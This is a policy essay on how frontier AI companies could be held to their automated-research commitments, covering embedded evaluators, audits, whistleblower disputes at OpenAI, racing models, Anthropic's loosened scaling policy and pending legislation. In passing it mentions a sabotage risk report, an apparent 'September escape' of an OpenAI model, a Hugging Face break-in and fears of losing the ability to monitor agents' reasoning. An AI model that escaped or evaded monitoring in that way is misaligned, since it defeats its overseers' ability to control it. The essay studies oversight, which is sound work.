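Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR's free tokens are a small problem, because METR could presumably afford to buy them. Access to unreleased models and internal records gives Anthropic more influence, because METR could not buy it. A commercial evaluator may have a further reason to soften its criticism if it hopes to renew its contract or sell the company other services.

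### Periodic audits and public disclosure

A company could instead bring in auditors at intervals. Anthropic tried a version of this in October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. This costs much less than keeping a team in the building, and the reviewers don't work alongside the people they judge. But they mostly rely on the case the company chooses to make.

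Periodic reviews are also slow. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers February to July and came out on 14 August. METR published its review of the section on automated research twelve weeks later, on 5 November. If a company broke a 14-day waiting period in February, readers might not learn of it for nine months. An embedded evaluator could catch it while the new model was still off limits.

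Audits of an automation policy have to cover conduct as well as models. Testing a finished model can show what it is able to do, but not whether staff used it for research during a waiting period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accordingly focuses on companies' safety and security practices. Shared standards for this work are starting to appear. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives developers more discretion, saying they may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. That flexibility makes sense for research into testing methods but works poorly for checking compliance, because a company could schedule the audit for a quarter when it is doing little automated research.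 A policy could instead fix the audit dates and require an additional audit whenever the company crosses a threshold.

Public disclosure takes little effort and lets anyone look for mistakes, including rivals with the expertise to spot them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found that Anthropic's 186-page August document revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. His view of it was moderately positive, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers would need access to the underlying records to test that presumption.

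The methods seem to work best together. Embedded evaluators are the only ones likely to catch a short breach in time, but they may come to sympathise with the staff they assess because they share an office. An occasional audit by a different organisation would help correct for that. Both the evaluations and the audits should end in a public report, even if parts are left out.

### Staff, officers and the board

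An employee will often be the first to notice a breach and will need someone to tell. A policy should name an officer who is responsible for it and can go to the board without permission from the people who run research.

Such a post can be unstable. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, left the role between July 2024 and April 2025, and that the company announced neither departure publicly. OpenAI then put safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates every year. The company said the rotation would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. It might, but a chair with a few months left is in a weak position to defend a rule that delays an important model. Longer terms would help, as would public notice whenever the responsible officer changes.

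Staff who report a breach also need protection, but it can be hard for outsiders to judge whether they have it, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

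Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He wrote that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, and denies sharing any.

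OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside assessors and on keeping models monitorable.

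Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI did not share the evidence from its investigation, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers have an interest in defending their own account. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise valid concerns and still mishandle information. But the dispute could make outside checking harder whoever is right. The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator learns much less from staff who think they could be fired for a frank answer.

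Clear rules would reduce that fear. A company could put in writing what staff may tell evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do by listing the exceptions. If it wanted to dismiss someone who had reported a breach or worked with an evaluator, it could give its reasons in writing and have a board member from outside management review the decision first. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would let employees raise problems without their managers present.

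### Where the checks are weak

Companies choose their own evaluators, and under a voluntary arrangement they can presumably choose different ones later, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI companies, METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but customers and legislators might most want those comparisons. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by companies. A company could partly meet these demands by appointing evaluators for a fixed term and publishing its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

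There are also few people who can do the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right if the task is to review everything, but six people can still check a few specific rules, especially by random sampling. That is a good reason for a policy to have few rules, each with clear evidence. The shortage would get worse if other developers followed Anthropic. Five companies with six evaluators each would need 30 people, and a ban on working at two companies at once would prevent the companies from sharing evaluators.

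Secrecy is harder to solve, because the companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) says its precautions include codenames for unreleased models and separate copies of its code that only the people on an evaluation can open. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Redaction protects secrets, but readers then have to take the evaluator's word for the findings. Infobae notes that METR's study of research speed leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator read the full text and state whether the evidence supports the public conclusions.

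The most serious weakness is that publishing a bad finding seems, alone, to put only mild pressure on a company. METR criticised Anthropic's account of automated research in the February Risk Report and criticised it again in the August one. METR accepted that the risk was low, so neither review was a reason to halt anything.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to stop what it is doing. The reported terms of METR's agreement cover access and publication, but they don't allow METR to stop a training run or require Anthropic to act on what METR finds.

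A policy could require the company to respond to an evaluator's findings. If the evaluator found that staff had used a new model for capabilities research during a waiting period, the policy could require the company to cut off their access to the model that day, remove the results of that research from the next model's training and restart the wait. If the two sides disagreed about a measurement, the evaluator could take it to the board within a week, and the company would have to publish its answer. These duties would increase the consequences of a breach. But the company would still carry them out itself, and if it refused, the evaluator could only publish the refusal or leave.

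## Why a company's own policy may not bind it

If a company ignores its evaluators, little besides its own wish to keep its word makes it follow a voluntary policy. There are good reasons to doubt that it will keep its word under pressure. The company makes the promise when it is easy to keep, and must still keep it when it has the most to gain from breaking it. It also judges its own compliance and can rewrite the policy. If it alone holds back, its rivals gain. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that introduced this kind of policy, called it a first step and predicted that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

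### A promise that falls due at the worst moment

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the time it is made but no longer best when it has to be carried out. A company that promises to pause at some future capability level gives up nothing at first, because none of its models is near that level, and it gains goodwill and new staff right away. By the time a model reaches that level, the company has already had most of the benefit of promising, and the model may be the most valuable thing it has ever built.

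Suppose that making the promise brings a company $200 million in benefits, that there is a 10% chance it will later have to pause, and that a pause would cost $5 billion (all figures are invented). A company that intends to keep the promise faces an expected cost of $500 million, which exceeds the benefits, so it has no financial reason to promise. If breaking the promise would cost only $1 billion in lost trust, a company that plans to break it faces an expected cost of $100 million and expects to gain $100 million overall. The promise becomes credible only when breaking it would cost more than pausing. Real companies may also care about safety for its own sake, which makes keeping the promise more attractive, but outsiders can't observe how much they care.

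Rules on automated research have this problem in a strong form, because they cost more to keep as models get better at research.

### Why racing pays

Rivals make the problem worse. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their research or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
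| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever Company B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Exchanging promises beforehand makes no difference, because each company would still do better by breaking its promise.

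This result depends on the payoffs, which several real conditions could change. The most direct is a penalty for racing, such as fines, lost customers or departing staff. If the penalty lowers a company's payoff by more than 1, the company does better by showing restraint, whatever its rival does. The penalty must be larger if a breach might go unnoticed. With a 50% chance of detection, it must exceed 2.

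Repeating the choice can also encourage restraint. Suppose the companies face the same choice many times, and each will race for ever once the other has raced. A company that races then gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Restraint is the better choice if each company values the next round at least a third as much as the current one (if d is the relative value of the next round, 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d) gives d ≥ 1/3). Slow detection raises this threshold. If a company can race for three rounds before its rival responds, d must be at least 0.69, the cube root of a third. And if a company expects one burst of automated research to put it permanently ahead, the prospect of its rival racing later won't deter it.

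Racing alone might also be worth less than 4, because a reckless company could suffer an incident of its own. If it is worth only 2, each company would hold back as long as it was sure the other would too, so the problem becomes one of trust. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, which fits this version. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, is less hopeful. He writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

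The temptation to break a rule also depends on how much the rule slows a company down. A 14-day waiting period that sets a company back by 2.8 days of progress gives a rival very little advantage, so the company gains little by breaking it. A pause of several months is much closer to the game in the table.

### A model with a dial for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams can give up safety for a better chance of building the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

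If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. In the two-team case, lowering e to 0.5 eliminates the risk. So does keeping e at 1 and raising μ to 2, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

More information can increase the danger. If the two teams in the first example know their own capabilities before they choose, the risk is 67% instead of 50%. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a stronger team then has to cut some too. An outside check that shows a rival is keeping its safety rules might therefore slow a race, but it might speed the race up if it also reveals how capable the rival's unreleased models are.

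The model assumes one race with one winner, in which extra safety always slows a team down and every team understands the risk it is taking. Real developers share a market, release many models and disagree about the danger, so the percentages are only illustrations. The direction of the effects is more useful, and suggests that promises of restraint get harder to keep as competitors become more numerous or more hostile.

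### Marking and rewriting one's own rules

A company that breaks its policy may never have to admit it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard test of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators help with the first two conditions but not the third. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design, though the ratings are one person's judgement.

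Companies mostly oversee their own compliance. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) points out that Google DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council reviews how the company implements its framework. Ayobami also notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and limits, despite a commitment to report such information publicly.

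Even when a company assesses itself honestly, it can respond to a lapse by loosening the rule. A bank that filed a report late would not expect its regulator to do that. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found a few lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and one set was not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic disclosed the lapses and judged that the risk was minimal. But the new version of the policy doubled the interval to six months and replaced the numerical buffer with a more general requirement.

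A company can also change a rule just as it starts to apply. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next security standard withstand sophisticated insiders, and it activated that standard for new models the same month. Anthropic said that the threats in question did not depend much on insiders stealing a model. Karnofsky writes that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both may be true, but only the first is a reason to think that the weaker standard was safe enough.

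Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the entry-level threshold, along with the duty to make a case, once a model reached it, that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It kept only a higher threshold, for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

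In April, Anthropic specified that this meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company revised the threshold again in July, so that it would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Each change has a defensible reason. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this has been difficult to define. But all of these changes made the threshold harder to cross while the company's models were getting closer to it.

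### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training if scaling outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

The pledge had an exception from the beginning, which was later broadened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, traces its history. In 2023 the exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic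 would then have to make the case to the US government for regulation.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Slower studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate. Finally, it said that some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense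 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's account is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the expected protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect, and he didn't think slowing down like this would be a good idea for Anthropic. He felt that the approaching thresholds were distorting the company's risk assessments. Williams and Freund point out that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger a pause.

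Karnofsky's defence of the change is reasonable. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the policy was meant to push companies to build safeguards sooner. There is some evidence that it did. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy. The company activated those protections in May 2025 even though it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Rigid promises can also commit a company to the wrong work. Karnofsky worries that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security.

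In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Critics in the same discussion argued that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the pledge was binding.

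Williams and Freund had already considered a pause unlikely. After initially reacting negatively, they concluded that dropping the pledge was better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. That seems right, but accepting it means largely accepting the critics' point, since the pledge lasted only until the company could see how much it would have to give up to keep it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and remains free to pause, and it later chose to delay a pre-training run by six weeks, but it no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards are inadequate.

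### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Other developers' policies have exceptions too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change. Google DeepMind's framework makes some measures conditional on other developers adopting similar ones.

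In the two-company game, such a clause protects a careful company from ending up with 0. But it also lets one careless developer release all the others from their promises. Each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, usually without seeing them.

Under Anthropic's current policy, Version 3.4, rivals' conduct can also be a reason to do more. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as, roughly, one that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it needs time to match its competitors' safety and there is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk.

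Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. A pause would probably be most valuable then, but that is also when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision open. A conditional commitment that named rivals also sign could cover part of this gap.

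### What happened to other voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as model testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The indicators for the security of model weights looked for evidence of cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who could access the weights. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

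The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. The average score for securing model weights is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the detailed results. The two differ because Palantir has full marks in the table of scores but is listed in the text among the companies with zero. Either average is worrying for a policy that depends on keeping the weights secure.

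These scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company could have excellent security and score zero because it published no details, and it might have good reason to keep those details from thieves. Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either.

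A high score also doesn't mean that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. We can conclude only that outsiders could confirm about half of the indicators more than a year after most companies had signed, not that companies kept half of their promises. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so outsiders could have the same trouble confirming whether its signatories keep their promises.

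The chemical industry is a better test because researchers could measure the outcome. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association set up Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices with no explicit penalties for poor performance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

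AI companies may differ from the chemical companies that King and Lenox studied. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, though the study scored only what companies disclosed. King and Lenox could check performance because US law required factories to report their toxic releases. There is no comparable public record of how AI companies use their models internally, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

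### OpenAI stopped without a legal order

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is the best evidence that a company can hold itself back. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By the end of September, it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

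No court or regulator had ordered any of this. In the two-company game, OpenAI would have carried on.

Self-protection partly explains the training pauses. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident like it could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away, so racing was no longer worth 4 to OpenAI, whatever its rivals did. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only six days after it restarted the large run. They are good evidence that a company will stop when its own systems have just caused visible harm, but weaker evidence that it would stop for a risk it only forecasts.

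The shelved release is harder to explain away, because OpenAI gave up a finished product over how the model behaved in tests. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost an upgrade rather than its main source of income, but a company that cared only about winning would probably have released the model. We therefore shouldn't assume that developers always break promises that hurt their business. But nobody has yet observed a leading company stopping for many months, before any incident, while its rivals continue.

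### Who could hold a company to its word

In the game, restraint is the better choice once the penalty for racing exceeds 1. Without a law, that penalty has to come from people the company depends on.

Reputation is the most obvious pressure on a company to keep its policy, but its effect seems limited. Anthropic lost some people's trust in February 2026. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still heading towards potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), though nobody knows how much better Anthropic would have done if it had kept the pledge. Harsh criticism can also backfire, because companies will promise less if critics treat every revision as a betrayal. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had believed that loosening it later was inherently dishonourable.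 It seems better to save the strongest criticism for companies that loosen a rule shortly before it would apply, or without a convincing explanation.

Staff probably have more power than the general public, because they are hard to replace. ABC News notes that in September industry leaders called for a slowdown after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning, although the timing doesn't prove that the resignation caused the calls. Anthropic's policy protects people who report breaches from retaliation, and it rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But in July 2026 Anthropic reduced the group guaranteed to see its fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It did this for security reasons, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something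 important.

Staff can also oppose restraint. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, and most of the company's employees threatened to leave. He returned within days. Employees with shares may lose money from a long pause, so they may not always defend a policy that requires one.

Customers would notice an unreliable product, but they have less reason to enforce a rule on internal research, because a company that automates its research faster may sell them a better product. A large customer that did care could write the policy into its contract, with a right to leave or get a refund if the company broke it. That would give the policy some legal force without new legislation.

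An insurer could raise its price, or refuse cover, if a company dropped its waiting period or failed an audit. To set a sensible price, the insurer would need to know how often automated research causes losses, and there is little experience to base an estimate on. Insurance also works only for losses that someone could make the company pay. A catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth, so it would have little financial reason to insure against the part it could never pay.

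#### Corporate form

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Directors who want to pause can therefore defend the decision even if it reduces profits. But the law does much less to make reluctant directors pause, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike this balance, and the public can't sue.

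Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of its directors. Under Version 3.4, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. It has a weaker role in changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose and the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

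A company that wanted to bind itself more tightly could require the trust's consent and 90 days' public notice before loosening a rule, and keep the old rule in force for any model already in training. It could still tighten rules quickly. A determined board and trust could still remove a rule together, but staff, customers and evaluators would have time to object before the change mattered. The company would also find it harder to rewrite a threshold in the same month a model reached it.

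#### Stock-market listing

Listing on a stock exchange makes it riskier for a company to misdescribe its conduct. Investors can sue over false statements that matter to the share price, so a company that claims in a filing to observe a 14-day waiting period has a strong reason to observe it. Listing also makes it easier to sue over a company's public benefit. Shareholders in a private Delaware company need 2% of the shares between them to bring such a case, but in a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough.

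However, the safest way for a company to avoid making a false promise is to keep its promises vague. Anthropic already describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a listed company's lawyers would have more reason to prefer that wording. Investors who bought shares for growth would also see the cost of a pause in the next quarter's results, while any safety benefit would be hard to measure. ABC News reports that OpenAI is holding off on going public this year while it continues its safety efforts, which may mean that it has recognised this conflict. On balance, listing seems likely to make companies more truthful about their rules but less willing to adopt expensive ones.

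## How governments could enforce the commitments

A law could penalize developers that break their commitments, which customers, staff and investors mostly fail to do. It could also apply to every frontier developer in the country, so that a careful company would not fall behind a domestic rival by keeping its rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk, even if the others operate safely.

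### From punishing lies to blocking training

A law's effect depends on what it punishes. Suppose a company has promised a 14-day waiting period, and its staff use the new model for capabilities research on day five. The table orders six kinds of law from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of law | When it would catch the company | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Punish false statements | It claims to have kept the wait | Whether to have a rule, and whether to say anything about it |
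| Require disclosure | It leaves the breach out of a required report | Whether to have a rule, and whether to keep it |
| Make companies follow their own policies | Its published policy still contains the wait | How strict the policy is, and when to loosen it |
| Set minimum content | It breaks the wait, or never adopted one as long as the law requires | How to comply, and how to prove it |
| Require audits | The auditor finds the use in the logs | What to do about the finding, unless the law attaches duties to it |
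| License or block training and internal use | It lets staff use the model before the regulator has agreed | Everything below the level at which it needs permission |

Laws on false statements and disclosure punish dishonesty rather than rule-breaking, so a company that openly admitted to using the model on day five would comply with both kinds of law.

A law that requires companies to follow their own policies would punish the breach itself, but a company could avoid a waiting period by deleting it from its policy partway through. Legislators could prevent this by requiring long notice before a company loosens a rule. Even then, a company whose policy never included a waiting period would not have to wait, which is the main reason to set minimum content for these policies.

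Audits matter more than their place in the table suggests, because without them the government learns of a breach only if the company or a whistleblower reports it. Only licensing and blocking can stop risky work before it starts, but they demand the most from a regulator, who must judge a model that may not exist yet.

The stronger laws depend on the weaker ones. A regulator can't block a training run it doesn't know about, or judge a safety report without a standard to compare it with. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which lists obligations without stating which ones must be in place before others can work.

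### The state laws

US states have acted before Congress. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists three that have enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation and says that Anthropic supported them. Under this approach, developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report critical incidents. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Evidence from disclosure could later support more precise laws, and by June 2026 he thought it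 was time for them.

ARI calls the state laws necessary steps but objects that they do not ensure a company's framework is adequate. In the table's terms, the laws lack strong minimum content, so a company could publish a weak framework and describe it accurately.

There is already some evidence of how companies respond to such laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since a legal filing has to cover what the statute requires and a voluntary policy can cover more. But a promise in a company's best-known policy, or in an essay by its chief executive, may then have no legal force, so anyone judging a company's waiting period needs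 to know which document contains it.

A drafter also needs to check whether the current text of each statute makes it an offence for a developer to break its own framework, whether the duties cover automated research and models that only staff use, and how large the maximum penalty is. The same questions apply to the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. The answers determine whether a law adds anything to a responsible automation policy, because such a policy mostly restricts conduct before a model is released.

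### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of the laws in the table. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it includes no penalty for a company that ignores it.

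Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

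A company could carry out all four layers and still automate its research as fast as it liked, because none of them limits speed. But the accord covers training as well as deployment, so its auditors could in principle look at models before release. It might also make later legislation easier. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that signed this would find it awkward to argue that external audits are unworkable. For now, though, the accord lacks explicit penalties, which is also the main weakness of the chemical industry's code.

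### The bill that failed on the same day

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. A single objection is enough to defeat such a request. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, so it's unclear whether a majority would have supported it. Warner said he would keep pushing, but expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

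Separate talks on a bipartisan bill had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

The election improved the chances of a federal law, but not enough to make one likely soon. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass bills in the House on their own, but Trump can veto any that reach him, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House (290 − 259) and 11 in the Senate (67 − 56). Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto anything that passes.

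Some Republicans may support a narrower bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties back mandatory, risk-based frameworks for frontier developers, and mentions a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the threat of a veto because he thinks it could lead to light regulation that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Any resulting law is more likely to require disclosure than to give anyone the power to stop a training run.

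Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should act instead of the states because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would eventually give the federal government sole authority over cybersecurity, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, but would leave states their full authority until Congress has put a strong framework into effect. That order seems sensible, because removing state laws first would leave companies with fewer duties until the federal framework took effect.

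### Amodei's five principles

The plan that deals most directly with automated research comes from the head of a company it would restrict. Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November 2026:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with evaluators or regulators.
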